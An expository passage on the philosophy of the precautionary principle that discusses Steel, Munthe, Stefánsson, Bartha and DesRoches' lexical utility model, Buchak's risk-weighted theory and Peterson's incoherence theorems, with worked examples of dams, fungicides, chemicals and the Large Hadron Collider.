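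The water case shows how expensive a uniform law can be. Suppose a national law requires carbon filters everywhere. In the city, they prevent 800 illnesses for $8 million, or $10,000 each. A village of 500 people might pay $150,000 a year for a small filter. At the same rate of illness, the filter would prevent two illnesses every five years, at $375,000 each. The law could instead set a target and let each waterworks choose its method. The village could then bring in clean water by tanker if that were cheaper. If every method is expensive, the government must either pay far more to protect a villager than a city resident or leave the villager at greater risk.

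### The price of precaution

Munthe calls what people give up for protection the "price of precaution". In his 2020 article, he argues that a sound precautionary principle must balance the moral price of taking precautions against the moral price of failing to take them. Going without precautions exposes people to risks that nobody has shown to be acceptable, while taking them brings costs and risks of its own.

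Munthe objects that Steel's requirements do not provide this balance, because measures that are proportionate under different versions of the principle may differ radically in cost. For example, one city could accept 500 illnesses a year and buy carbon filters for $8 million, while another accepts 50 and buys membranes for $20 million. Each city chooses the cheapest consistent precaution that meets its target.

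Steel's procedure narrows this range somewhat, because a city that has set its target cannot pick whatever standard of evidence it likes. A third city could not avoid spending money by demanding proof that residents had already fallen ill, because a plausible mechanism is enough to justify the filters. But the procedure takes the target as given, so it cannot determine whether 50 or 500 is right.

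Steel could also reply with his distinction between what the principle recommends in a given context and whether people should follow it there. If paying for the membranes meant closing a children's hospital, a city could accept that its version of the principle recommends them and still decide that the hospital matters more. This keeps the principle from imposing absurd sacrifices, but only because the ethical judgement rests on some other principle.

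Munthe doubts that familiar moral theories can provide that judgement without modification. A theory based on rights has to assume that exposing someone to a risk is a kind of harm, which is what needs explaining. If drinking the by-product wrongs every resident, then a million people are wronged even with the membranes, although only 20 may fall ill. Theories that judge acts by their consequences don't easily explain how to weigh imposing a risk against actual harms and benefits. Munthe also rejects an absolute ban on risking some terrible outcome, because every option carries at least a slight chance of it. He wants a theory in which a greater or better-supported danger justifies greater sacrifices.

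Birch would let a citizens' panel set the price, and the Commission would leave it to politicians. Either approach could give the city a legitimate decision, but a panel member deciding whether preventing another illness is worth $67,000 still needs reasons for her vote. Munthe's theory is meant to supply those reasons, though his sketch allows both high and low prices depending on the circumstances.

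## Choosing when every option risks catastrophe

In the example of the crop fungus and the fungicide that could poison rivers, a rule may forbid the government from spraying and also from waiting, even though the government has to do one or the other. Steel's efficiency requirement can't settle the choice, because it ranks only precautions that have already passed the consistency test.

An obvious approach is to choose the option less likely to end in catastrophe. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches made this a formal decision rule in 2021 with their *lexical utility model*, which Steel and Bartha extended in 2023. The name refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

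### Two scales of value

The model scores every outcome twice. As Stefánsson sets it out, the score *u*₁ is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The score *u*₂ measures ordinary costs and benefits, such as money and jobs. If *p*(*s* | *A*) is the probability of a state of the world *s* when someone chooses option *A*, the expected scores are:

EU₁(*A*) = Σ *p*(*s* | *A*) × *u*₁(*A*, *s*)

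EU₂(*A*) = Σ *p*(*s* | *A*) × *u*₂(*A*, *s*)

The sums run over all possible states. The rule is to choose the option with the higher EU₁, and to use EU₂ only to break ties. Since *u*₁ is always −1 or 0, EU₁ is minus the chance of catastrophe.

Suppose the fungus has a 2% chance of causing famine if the government doesn't spray and a 1% chance if it does. Spraying is expensive, so its ordinary value is 10, compared with 100 for doing nothing.

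| Option | Chance of catastrophe | EU₁ | EU₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not spray | 2% | −0.02 | 100 |
| Spray, if the fungicide cannot reach the rivers | 1% | −0.01 | 10 |
| Spray, if the fungicide also has a 2% chance of poisoning the rivers | 3% | −0.03 | 10 |

If the rivers are safe, spraying is the better choice under the model, and would remain so even if the ordinary value of waiting were a million. In the last row, the chances of famine and poisoning add up to 3%, assuming the two would not happen together. Waiting is then the better choice, because spraying, the precaution, is the more dangerous option. Anyone comparing a pause in AI development with its continuation would also have to add up the catastrophic risks of each option.

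The lexical model is also more lenient than the consistency test, because it accepts a precaution that might itself cause a catastrophe as long as the precaution lowers the total chance of catastrophe. If the fungicide had a 0.5% chance of poisoning the rivers, the total for spraying would be 1.5%, still less than the 2% for waiting, so the model would favor spraying. A version of the precautionary principle that requires only a plausible mechanism would reject spraying because of the risk to the rivers.

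Giving catastrophe this priority conflicts with *continuity*, one axiom of standard decision theory. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, explain that the axiom treats all outcomes as comparable on one scale. If someone prefers a good harvest to a poor one, and a poor one to famine, she must find some gamble between the good harvest and famine exactly as attractive as the poor harvest, though the chance of famine in that gamble may be tiny but not zero. In the lexical model no such gamble exists, because a guaranteed poor harvest is better than any gamble that includes famine. The model keeps the other axioms and gives the same answers as the standard theory whenever no outcome is catastrophic.

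Treating catastrophe as infinitely bad on a single scale does not give it the same priority, as Smith (2025) shows in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. In Smith's example, a doctor has three medicines that would each cure a fatal disease. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20% with the first, 1% with the second and far below one in a million with the third. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three medicines come out equally bad and the doctor may give any of them. With two scales, she has to give the safest one. The difference matters most when every option risks catastrophe, because a single infinite scale then cannot rank any of the options.

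The government can use the model without exact probabilities, as long as it knows which option is safer. If estimates run from 0.5% to 1.5% for spraying and from 2% to 6% for waiting, it knows that spraying is safer. This helps less in the hardest cases, where defensible estimates might run from 1% to 5% for both options and nobody knows which is safer.

People may also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe, and the model leaves that judgement to the decision-maker. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne discuss rules that stop men who have sex with men from giving blood. Tests can't detect HIV for about ten days after infection, and health authorities excluded these men as a precaution because HIV was more common among them. Critics called the exclusion discrimination. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne add a score for ethical catastrophe, which people can rank above or below infection, or measure on the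 same scale.

Someone who ranks avoiding infection first must exclude the men if there is any chance of an infection, while someone who ranks avoiding discrimination first must admit them whatever the chance. Someone who puts both harms on one scale can trade them off. If she considers exclusion a thousandth as bad as an infection, she will admit the men when the chance of an infection is below one in 1,000. All three could agree about every medical fact. The model shows where they disagree, but it doesn't establish which ranking is right.

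### Dividing money among several catastrophes

Most governments face several possible catastrophes at once, and money they spend on one is unavailable for the others. Critics have called the precautionary principle irrational because it can't explain how to divide resources among catastrophic risks, or between those risks and everything else. Steel and Bartha respond in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) by proving which divisions maximise lexical utility under different assumptions.

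Stefánsson reports that, according to the model, if several catastrophes are equally bad and could occur together, a government should minimise the expected number of them. Other catastrophes are *terminal*, meaning that "once one occurs, it makes no difference what happens afterward". Human extinction is the most plausible example. For terminal catastrophes, the model implies that a government should minimise the probability that any of them occurs.

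Minimizing the expected number of catastrophes can conflict with minimizing the chance of at least one. Suppose there are two plans for dealing with the same two threats. Under the northern plan, each threat has a 10% chance of happening, but they share a cause, so either both happen or neither does. Under the southern plan, the chances are 7% and 8%, and the threats can't both happen. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.2 under the northern plan and 0.15 under the southern one, so the southern plan is better if each threat is a flood that would destroy a city. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is 10% under the northern plan and 15% under the southern one, so the northern plan is better if either threat would end humanity.

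Under the model, it also isn't always best to spend everything on one risk. Suppose two terminal threats each have a 4% chance of occurring and could not both happen. The first $50 million spent on either threat cuts its chance to 2%, and the next $50 million cuts it only to 1.5%. A government that spends $100 million on one threat faces a total risk of 5.5%, compared with 4% if it splits the money evenly.

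Steel and Bartha also argue that the model can recommend a balance between preventing disasters and other concerns, which is surprising in a rule that gives disasters absolute priority. Under the formula, this can happen when more spending no longer lowers the chance of catastrophe, because the options then tie on *u*₁ and ordinary value decides between them. According to Stefánsson, Steel and Bartha point out that models often assume that unlikely but possible events will not occur. An analyst who leaves out remote disasters will find such ties fairly often, but the balance she reaches will depend on which disasters she chose to leave out.

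### One more patient in intensive care

Stefánsson's objection concerns the line between catastrophe and everything else. In his lockdown case, a fringe expert's prediction of one extra intensive care patient meant that no economic gain could justify staying open. He argues that defenders of the model face a *trilemma*. A sharp line makes tiny differences decisive, while a vague one either makes the government's choices cyclical or leaves it with no permissible option.

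Defenders could avoid the jump by counting every death as a catastrophe, as Steel and Bartha suggest one might when deciding which patients to treat first. Stefánsson replies that a single death may be a catastrophe for a family or a small hospital ward, but not for a whole society choosing a policy. Counting deaths this way would also require large sacrifices, because a government that minimised the expected number of deaths regardless of other losses would have to lower most speed limits to walking pace.

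A vague line seems more natural, since nobody thinks one patient separates a bad month from a catastrophe. Suppose 600 patients in intensive care is clearly not a catastrophe, 1,000 clearly is, and no single patient makes the difference. Policy 0 leads to at most 600 patients. Policy 1 leads to at most 601, but brings an economic gain large enough to justify the extra patient. Policy 2 leads to at most 602 and brings a further gain, and so on up to Policy 400, which leads to at most 1,000.

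Each policy is better than the one before it. But Policy 400 leads to 1,000 patients, which is clearly catastrophic, so Policy 0 is better than Policy 400 however large the total gain. The ranking is therefore circular. Comparing all 401 policies at once doesn't help, because each is worse than some other policy.

A defender might answer that somewhere in the middle it is unclear whether the next policy is better. Stefánsson replies that if the government may then choose either policy, it can still go round the circle. If it may choose neither, and those are its only options, the model leads to the paralysis that Sunstein complained of. Saying that it is unclear what the government may do only raises the same question again. He also does not think the government can escape by sticking to its earlier decisions, because the ranking of public policies should depend on the policies and not on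 the history of whoever is choosing.

A sharp threshold probably does the least damage in practice. But however large its benefits, a policy that might exceed the threshold by one patient still ranks below any policy that couldn't. Using several thresholds, as in the salmon example, would not make the jump less abrupt, because in a lexical model each threshold takes absolute priority over everything below it.

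### The Large Hadron Collider

Some catastrophes, such as human extinction, don't come in degrees. The number of patients is then no longer the problem, but Stefánsson finds that the probabilities lead to the same trilemma.

Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, first ran its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that the experiment might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Opponents brought court cases, including one at the European Court of Human Rights, and lost. CERN's safety review concluded that there was no danger, because nature had already produced such collisions many times. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead, but he doubts that anyone could be 100% certain that the critics were wrong. If going ahead had even a one in a trillion chance of ending humanity and cancelling had none, then under the lexical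 model CERN had to cancel, however much physicists might have learned.

A defender can object that cancelling also carries some risk, since the lost knowledge might have helped to avert another disaster. Stefánsson answers that, under the model, the choice would then depend on which option had the lower chance of extinction, however small the difference. In practice, nobody could tell which option that was. Manson's argument from the many gods applies here, because each option could conceivably lead to disaster by a route whose probability nobody can estimate.

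Defenders could instead tell decision-makers to ignore risks below a *de minimis* threshold, such as one in a billion. The jump then occurs at the threshold. If a second dissenting professor raised CERN's estimate from just below one in a billion to just above it, CERN would have to cancel. If the threshold is vague, the circle returns. Stefánsson imagines God repeatedly offering a government a higher national income in return for a slightly greater chance of extinction. Each offer seems better than the last, until the risk is clearly too large to ignore.

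Smith finds another weakness in such thresholds. Suppose one of 10 million identical pills is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. If we may ignore risks below one in 5 million, we may hand a friend a pill. If ten are poisoned, the chance of poisoning is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if we list each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 10 million, and we may ignore them all. The verdict depends on how we describe the outcomes, even though the danger is the same.

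Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. Stefánsson thinks a precise measure of abnormality leads to the same jump as a precise probability. Björn Lundgren and Stefánsson raise three further objections. Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and outlines ways to modify the proposal. The dispute is unresolved, so a defender of the lexical model can't yet rely on a threshold to remove the model's extreme verdicts.

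### The case for an approximate rule

Bartha and DesRoches defend the model on practical grounds that don't require it to be correct in theory. Governments sometimes must make very high-stakes decisions when nobody knows the relevant values and probabilities well enough to apply the standard theory. Within the realistic range of those values and probabilities, there may also be no ordinary benefit that would persuade people to accept more risk of catastrophe. A rule that ignores ordinary benefits would then be a reasonable simplification. Steel and Bartha similarly expect the model to be a good enough approximation and produce better results in practice than one that requires precise probabilities.

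The fungus example shows when they are likely to be right. Suppose an analyst using the standard theory treats famine as a loss of *L* on the same scale as ordinary costs. Assuming the rivers are safe, spraying is better if:

10 − 0.01*L* > 100 − 0.02*L*

Spraying is better whenever *L* is more than 9,000. If advisers disagree about whether famine is a loss of 50,000 or 5 million, the government doesn't need to settle the disagreement and can use the lexical model to choose spraying. Now suppose that spraying lowers the chance of famine by only one in a million. Spraying is then better only if *L* is more than 90 million, so both advisers would reject it, but under the lexical model the government should still spray.

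The model is therefore a good approximation when the options differ substantially in their chance of catastrophe, but a bad one when they hardly differ, as in Stefánsson's cases. He concedes that these cases rely on unrealistically exact predictions, and that people with little time and poor data may do better with the lexical model than with the alternatives. He is less impressed by Bartha and DesRoches's main defence, that the model accurately describes how people reason about precaution. If it does, the precautionary principle may share the model's faults.

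### Risks that could absorb every resource

The lexical model gives a government no reason to stop spending on prevention while another dollar would still lower the chance of catastrophe. Munthe (2019) argues in *The Black Hole Challenge* that any precautionary theory has a similar difficulty with *existential risks*. By this he means gaps in our knowledge that include the possibility of an ultimate harm, such as the end of humanity.

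With an ordinary chemical, deciding eventually matters more than another year of tests. But if the possible harm is the loss of everything valuable, it is hard to see what could matter more than making sure it won't happen. Each existential risk therefore seems to justify spending all our time and money on understanding and preventing it, which is why Munthe compares these risks to black holes. Steel's efficiency requirement doesn't prevent this, because a government could buy every bit of extra safety at the lowest available price and still spend everything it had.

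Munthe thinks people who want to give existential risks high priority should explain why they don't also attend mass, as insurance against eternal torment. Olle Häggström, who has written a book on such risks, replies with the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Munthe answers that there are also many imaginable ways for humanity to end. Häggström adds that the evidence for existential risks is better than the evidence for hell, and that he asks only for moderate efforts to investigate them. Munthe considers any evidence threshold arbitrary and asks what could justify moderation when the harm is so great.

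Häggström's point about evidence is stronger than Munthe allows. Astronomers have found craters from large asteroids, and a knowledge condition that requires a plausible mechanism can distinguish asteroids from eternal torment without an arbitrary number. But such a condition determines only which threats deserve a response, not whether to spend a million dollars or a trillion on asteroids, so Munthe's question about limits remains.

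The lexical model partly limits spending on any one threat, because it counts the total chance of catastrophe. A country that spent everything on asteroid defence would have no hospitals to contain an epidemic and perhaps no functioning government, so its total risk would rise. A country following the model would therefore have to maintain farms, schools and clinics, but only as far as they helped to prevent catastrophe. It could pay for a concert hall only once no other use of the money would lower the risk at all.

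Munthe sketches two ways to set a limit. One uses a "good enough" option. A new farm technology might present ten options, from using it immediately to never using it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If the sixth is good enough, choosing less research is irresponsible, and choosing more becomes increasingly hard to justify. Munthe argues that the standard for "good enough" must be absolute, because an existential risk would dominate any compromise among whatever is at stake in each decision. Under an absolute standard, for instance, we would not have to give up on clean drinking water to pay for moving humanity to another star. But he admits that nobody has yet worked out what the standard is.

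His other suggestion, which he finds slightly more promising, is to fix the limits in advance for practical reasons. People are reluctant to start a vast project with no end in sight, and once they have started one they find reasons to continue. A government could commit a fixed sum to asteroid defence for ten years and specify what findings would justify more. The sum would be somewhat arbitrary, but Munthe thinks that is acceptable because the limit is meant to get people to act sensibly. Such limits resemble the deadlines that keep research from becoming an excuse for delay. This reasoning is a better argument for having a limit than for any particular limit, since it would also support a budget ten times as large.

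### Extra weight instead of absolute priority

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes giving bad outcomes extra weight while still allowing good ones to count. The standard theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Buchak begins with the worst outcome and adds the improvement offered by each better one, multiplied by a function *r* of the chance of doing at least that well. With only two outcomes, a worse one of value *w* and a better one of value *b* that has probability *p*, the formula is:

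value = *w* + *r*(*p*) × (*b* − *w*)

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is the standard theory. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², so that a 90% chance of the better outcome counts as only 81%.

Buchak applies this to a simplified choice between two climate policies. With unrestricted emissions, future people face a 5% chance of drastic warming, valued at −10,000, and otherwise gain 500. Limiting emissions reduces that chance to 1%, but also reduces the gain to 0. For a fairly cautious person, Buchak uses *r*(*p*) = *p* to the power of 2.5, which gives the worst 5% of outcomes about 12% of the weight. The last column below shows how large the gain would have to be, instead of 500, to justify unrestricted emissions.

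| Rule | Unrestricted emissions | Limits | Better policy | Gain that would justify unrestricted emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | −25 | −100 | Unrestricted emissions | More than about 421 |
| Buchak's cautious person | −764 | −248 | Limits | More than about 1,086 |
| Lexical model | 5% chance of catastrophe | 1% chance of catastrophe | Limits | No gain would be enough |

The cautious person reaches the same verdict as the lexical model but would change her mind if the benefits roughly doubled. Buchak thinks it is unreasonable to ignore everything except the worst case, because doing so gives no value to the chance of things going well.

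People can reasonably differ about how cautious to be, so someone has to choose *r*. Buchak argues that when we decide for others and don't know their attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a driver who finds the back seat belts broken needs her passengers' permission to drive anyway, but she doesn't need their permission to repair the belts and arrive late. We can't ask future people whether they would accept a risk of drastic warming, so we should choose cautiously for them. Buchak speculates that giving the worse half of outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution.

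If we pass up a large benefit out of caution, future people who would gladly have taken the risk might also blame us. Buchak admits to having no explanation for why this complaint counts for less, and relies on our ordinary practice of treating caution as the default. That may be enough for seat belts, but it is less convincing when caution would leave many people poor, because poverty can be as hard to forgive as an accident.

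Buchak's method avoids the lexical model's jumps because a small change in probability changes the score only slightly. For very small risks, the cautious person above counts a catastrophe at about two and a half times its actual probability. If a dissenting professor raised CERN's estimate from one in a trillion to two in a trillion, the change would barely affect the decision unless the loss were astronomically large. Buchak adds that the method satisfies the decision-making principles that, according to Martin Peterson's theorem, conflict with the precautionary principle.

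To achieve this smoothness, Buchak needs more information. Someone has to estimate how bad drastic warming would be compared with a more prosperous economy, whereas a government using the lexical model doesn't need that kind of figure. The method also doesn't guarantee a limit on spending. If we place an enormous value on humanity's entire future, even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction may outweigh everything else.

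### Considering trade-offs first

In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) considers reversing the order of the lexical model. The government would first weigh costs and benefits under every defensible combination of probabilities and values, and keep each option that is best under at least one combination. It would then use a cautious rule to choose among the remaining options.

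In the fungus example, spraying was better than waiting if famine counted as a loss of more than 9,000. If defensible figures run from 5,000 to 20,000, each option is best on some of them, so neither is ruled out and the cautious rule selects spraying. If the figures run only from 1,000 to 5,000, waiting is best on all of them and the cautious rule isn't needed. The government thus uses precaution when defensible figures disagree about which option is best, but it doesn't give up a benefit that all of them support.

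This approach would probably have let CERN run the collider, since on most estimates the experiment's value far exceeded the minute risk. But the result depends on which estimates count as defensible. If one physicist could reasonably defend a risk estimate high enough to make cancelling the best option, cancelling would remain on the list, and the cautious rule would select it.

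## Whether a precautionary decision rule can be coherent at all

In the cases so far, precautionary rules ran into trouble because their remedies were dangerous. An immediate ban on fossil fuels, for example, failed Steel's consistency test because it could lead to famine. In his 2006 article *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that even if no remedy had side effects, a rule that ranks options by their chance of catastrophe would contradict other requirements of rational choice.

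Peterson proved two theorems, each about a different statement of the rule.

### Two designs for a sea wall

The simpler theorem is about a rule that considers only whether a catastrophe happens, not how bad it is. Write *C*(*X*) for the likelihood that option *X* ends in a catastrophe of any kind, *X* ≻ *Y* for "*X* is better than *Y*" and *X* ∼ *Y* for "*X* and *Y* are equally good". The rule has two halves:

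If *C*(*X*) < *C*(*Y*), then *X* ≻ *Y*.

If *C*(*X*) = *C*(*Y*), then *X* ∼ *Y*.

This conflicts with *covariance*, the requirement that, other things being equal, an option is better if its worse outcomes are less likely. Stewart gives a short proof, which a small table can illustrate. Suppose a coastal town is choosing between two sea wall designs.

| | No storm (90%) | Storm from the west (8%) | Storm from the east (2%) |
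|---|---|---|---|
| Design *X* | Nobody dies | 1,000 die | 10,000 die |
| Design *Y* | Nobody dies | 10,000 die | 1,000 die |

Each design has a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the rule ranks them equally. The designs differ only in which storm leads to the larger disaster. With *X* it is the rarer storm, so covariance instead ranks *X* above *Y*. No ranking can satisfy both requirements.

This theorem is a limited objection. A defender can keep the first half of the rule, drop the second, and choose *X* because its disaster, though likelier, is smaller. Stewart grants that defenders might want to do this.

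### A dam and a harvest

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, calls Peterson's second theorem "the most refined and powerful one". The theorem shows that no decision rule can meet all four conditions below. Here *F*(*X*) is the likelihood that *X* ends in catastrophe, *d* is a difference in likelihood large enough to matter, and *X* ≿ *Y* means *X* is at least as good as *Y*.

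| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | If two options risk equally bad catastrophes, neither of them negligibly unlikely, and *Y*'s is sufficiently more likely, *X* is better | If *F*(*Y*) − *F*(*X*) ≥ *d*, then *X* ≻ *Y* |
| Trade-off | A better chance of some ordinary good can exactly make up for some non-negligible rise in the chance of catastrophe | For a given *X*, there is a *Y* with *F*(*Y*) > *F*(*X*) and *X* ∼ *Y* |
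| Dominance | If *X* turns out at least as well as *Y* in every possible state of the world, *Y* is not better | If *X*(*s*) ≿ *Y*(*s*) for every state *s*, then not *Y* ≻ *X* |
| Ordering | One can compare any two options, and the comparisons are transitive | *X* ≿ *Y* or *Y* ≿ *X*; if *X* ≿ *Y* and *Y* ≿ *Z*, then *X* ≿ *Z* |

Peterson calls the trade-off condition "Archimedean". Boyer-Kassem illustrates it with a gamble that has an equal chance of +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 makes it better by the same amount. Making both changes leaves the average at zero, so someone who judges gambles by their averages finds the original and the changed gamble equally good.

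The proof is easiest to follow in a later version by Stefánsson, in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. He drops the dominance condition and requires only that the ordinary good at least make up for the added danger. Suppose a government is deciding how much water to keep behind an old dam. More water means better harvests but a greater chance that the dam will burst and flood a town.

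| Water level | Dam bursts | Good harvest | Poor harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0% | 40% | 59.0% |
| Medium | 1.4% | 60% | 38.6% |
| High | 1.8% | 80% | 18.2% |
| Full | 2.2% | 97% | 0.8% |

Let *d* be one percentage point. Each step up adds 0.4 points to the chance of a burst, which is less than *d*, so the precaution condition doesn't forbid it, and the government thinks the better harvest is worth the added risk. Medium is therefore at least as good as low, high at least as good as medium, and full at least as good as high. By transitivity, full is at least as good as low. But full is 1.2 points more likely than low to end in a burst, which is more than *d*, so the precaution condition ranks low above full.

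The government could avoid the contradiction by accepting smaller and smaller increases in the chance of catastrophe, but it would then give up the trade-off condition. If it accepted a rise of 0.4 points, then 0.2, then 0.1, and kept halving, the total would never reach 0.8 points. But once the steps became negligible, it would be refusing any real increase in danger at that water level, however good the harvest. Stefánsson assumes that the chance of catastrophe can rise far enough for the contradiction to arise. He considers this assumption innocent, though he says that resisting it would be worth examining.

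### Catastrophes nobody has listed

Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but disputes three of his assumptions. One is that the decision-maker can list the possible states of the world. He cites Andrew Stirling and David Gee, who think precaution matters most when nobody can list them. Their examples include the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer and the link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in humans. An engineer choosing a refrigerant in 1930 could not have compared the chances of ozone loss, because nobody had thought of it. The theorem does not cover such cases, which may be the important ones.

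In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) maintains that he can meet each objection. He answers this one by saying that the theorem makes no assumption about "what the decisionmaker knows" (quoted in Boyer-Kassem 2017, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*). It requires only that likelihoods and outcomes have a ranking, which someone with more information could work out. Boyer-Kassem accepts this for likelihoods but not for outcomes. For example, complete information about a dead river and a closed factory might still not settle which is worse.

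Stefánsson adds that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise decision rule, cautious or not, for people who know that their list of outcomes is incomplete. A defender could restrict the precautionary principle to such cases. But the rule would then stop applying as soon as researchers learned which option was more dangerous, even though that information is useful for taking precautions. Steel could not accept this restriction, because he applies the principle in some cases where probabilities are available.

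### A leak with many ways to go wrong

Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's precaution condition compares only the most likely way each option could end in catastrophe. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can use one of two methods. Method *Y* kills the team if a certain valve has failed, and there is a 15% chance that it has. Method *X* kills the team if any of five devices explodes. Each has about a 6% chance of exploding, and no two can explode together, so *X* is fatal about 30% of the time. Applying Peterson's condition means comparing 6% with 15% and choosing *X*, even though *X* is more dangerous.

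Peterson replies that it is better to merge the five explosions into one state, and that traditional decision theory also sometimes gives different answers to different descriptions of a problem. Boyer-Kassem objects that the five explosions are different events that could do different amounts of harm, and that Peterson does not explain why the merged description is better.

Stefánsson proposes applying the condition only where each option could lead to just one catastrophe. This removes the counterexample but doesn't save the precautionary rule, because a general rule is false if it implies something false about simple cases. The dam is a simple case, since a burst is the only possible catastrophe.

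### Whether anything can make up for catastrophe

Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to the trade-off condition. Peterson describes the idea behind precaution as the view that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if that means giving up enormous benefits. The trade-off condition conflicts with that idea, and Peterson grants in his reply that the two are "at odds". Boyer-Kassem concludes that someone who believes in precaution violates only a condition she never accepted. On his reading, the theorem merely shows where the precautionary principle departs from cost-benefit analysis.

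He is right that the theorem can't show that such a person contradicts herself, but few defenders of the principle want to take her position. Stefánsson quotes Steel's remark that defences of the principle "often dismiss absolutist interpretations as unfair distortions". Stefánsson also points out that most people endorse research on artificial intelligence, despite warnings that it might lead to catastrophe, because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses. Anyone who reasons this way accepts some trade-off between the risk of catastrophe and other benefits.

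Steel objects to the trade-off condition on narrower grounds. He imagines an official who can sort outcomes only into excellent, good, poor and catastrophic, and evidence only into a few grades from "merely possible" to "strong". She could only decide arbitrarily how much more evidence for a catastrophe would exactly offset better evidence for an excellent result. Stefánsson's version avoids this problem, since the government in the dam example only had to judge the higher water level at least as good and never had to find two levels exactly equal.

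The same change answers part of Boyer-Kassem's worry that some goods are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. Stefánsson imagines scoring people's lives from 1 to 10 for pleasure and for freedom. There may be no fact about whether a life with 4 for pleasure and 6 for freedom is better than one with 6 for pleasure and 4 for freedom. Yet a life with 10 for pleasure and 2 for freedom may be at least as good as one with 2 for pleasure and 3 for freedom. Some trade-offs can therefore be clear even between incommensurable goods. Stefánsson admits that he has little hope of persuading someone who thinks that no benefit could ever justify a greater chance of catastrophe.

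### Approving two chemicals

A defender who accepts trade-offs might avoid the circle in the dam example by replacing the difference *d* with a threshold. Any option with a chance of catastrophe above, say, 1% would then be worse than any option with a chance of an equally bad catastrophe at or below 1%. This ranking is transitive. Low water, at exactly 1%, is the only level that doesn't exceed the threshold, so it comes first, and the government can rank the other three by weighing harvests against danger. But Stefánsson shows that this version violates a different requirement, which he calls *sub-alternative dominance*. If one plan is at least as good as another in each of its parts, it should be at least as good as a whole. For example, someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in every season should prefer to live in Boston all year.

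His main example is the planner from earlier who approves farm chemicals. Suppose the threshold is 1% and there are two new chemicals, each of which would replace an older product.

| | Chance of catastrophe from the first product | Chance of catastrophe from the second product | Chance of catastrophe from the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both old products | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 0.2% |
| Approve both new chemicals | 0.6% | 0.6% | About 1.2% |

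Each new chemical falls below the threshold on its own, and the planner judges that the larger harvest is worth the extra half a percentage point. Approval is therefore better in each part, and sub-alternative dominance implies that approving both is at least as good as approving neither. But approving both crosses the threshold, so the rule ranks it below keeping the old products.

The requirement would be unreasonable if the parts affected each other. Someone can sensibly prefer a few drinks to none on any given evening, yet still prefer never drinking to drinking every evening. Two chemicals might each be harmless alone but poisonous together. Stefánsson therefore limits the requirement to plans whose parts don't interact in this way. The parts in the table don't, since the total comes from two independent risks.

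Breaking this requirement seems less serious than breaking transitivity. A 1.2% chance of catastrophe is twice as large as a 0.6% chance, so a planner who would allow either chemical but not both need not be confused. Stefánsson says that such conflicts might not count as inconsistencies in most senses. He stresses their practical drawback instead, which is close to Thoma's problem with accumulating risks. A planner who uses the risk budget described earlier openly accepts this drawback, because whether the budget allows the second chemical depends on whether the planner has approved the first.

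Going back to ignoring small differences would not help, because Stefánsson proves that, given trade-offs, the rule with *d* violates both sub-alternative dominance and transitivity. A defender could also let the threshold vary so that verdicts on the parts always matched the verdict on the whole, but Stefánsson doubts that such a flexible rule could guide anyone.

Boyer-Kassem (2019), in *Comment*, challenges the scope of these results by drawing on the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how groups can combine their members' opinions consistently. Conflicts between parts and wholes also arise in that field, so they are not peculiar to precaution. Suppose three experts vote on whether a chemical is toxic and whether it reaches rivers. One believes both claims, one believes only the first and one believes only the second. Each claim wins two votes to one, yet only one expert thinks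 that a toxic chemical is reaching the rivers.

### Stewart's weaker assumptions

Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend Peterson's theorem to outcomes that have no common measure, because its trade-off and ordering conditions would both need rewriting. Stewart rewrites the trade-off condition and drops the ordering condition. He assumes only that we can pick out at least one acceptable option from any list. Two options may both be acceptable because they are equally good or because nobody can compare them. He also allows some pairs of events to have no ranking by likelihood, and treats the list of states as provisional.

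His version of the theorem needs just two conditions:

- *Precaution:* if *Y* is sufficiently more likely than *X* to end in an equally bad catastrophe, *Y* is not acceptable when *X* is the only alternative.
- *Trade-off:* there is at least one pair of options in which *Y* is sufficiently more likely than *X* to end in catastrophe and is still acceptable.

For the pair in the second condition, *Y* would have to be both acceptable and unacceptable. This short proof mostly confirms Boyer-Kassem's view that precaution and trade-offs conflict directly. But it also shows that a defender who appeals to incommensurability would need to establish that there is no case in which a benefit makes a sufficiently more dangerous option acceptable. Showing that people can't compare *some* catastrophes with *some* benefits would not be enough.

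However, Stewart's trade-off condition is stronger than Stefánsson's in one respect, because it requires an acceptable option that is *sufficiently* more dangerous, while Stefánsson's requires only some increase in danger. A government that would accept 0.4 points of extra risk for a better harvest, but never a full point at once, can reject Stewart's condition. Its position then leads to contradiction only through the chain of small steps, and that argument still depends on transitivity.

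### What each defender gives up

| Position | What it gives up | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Boyer-Kassem's reading of the principle | The trade-off condition | At least some increases in the chance of catastrophe are beyond compensation |
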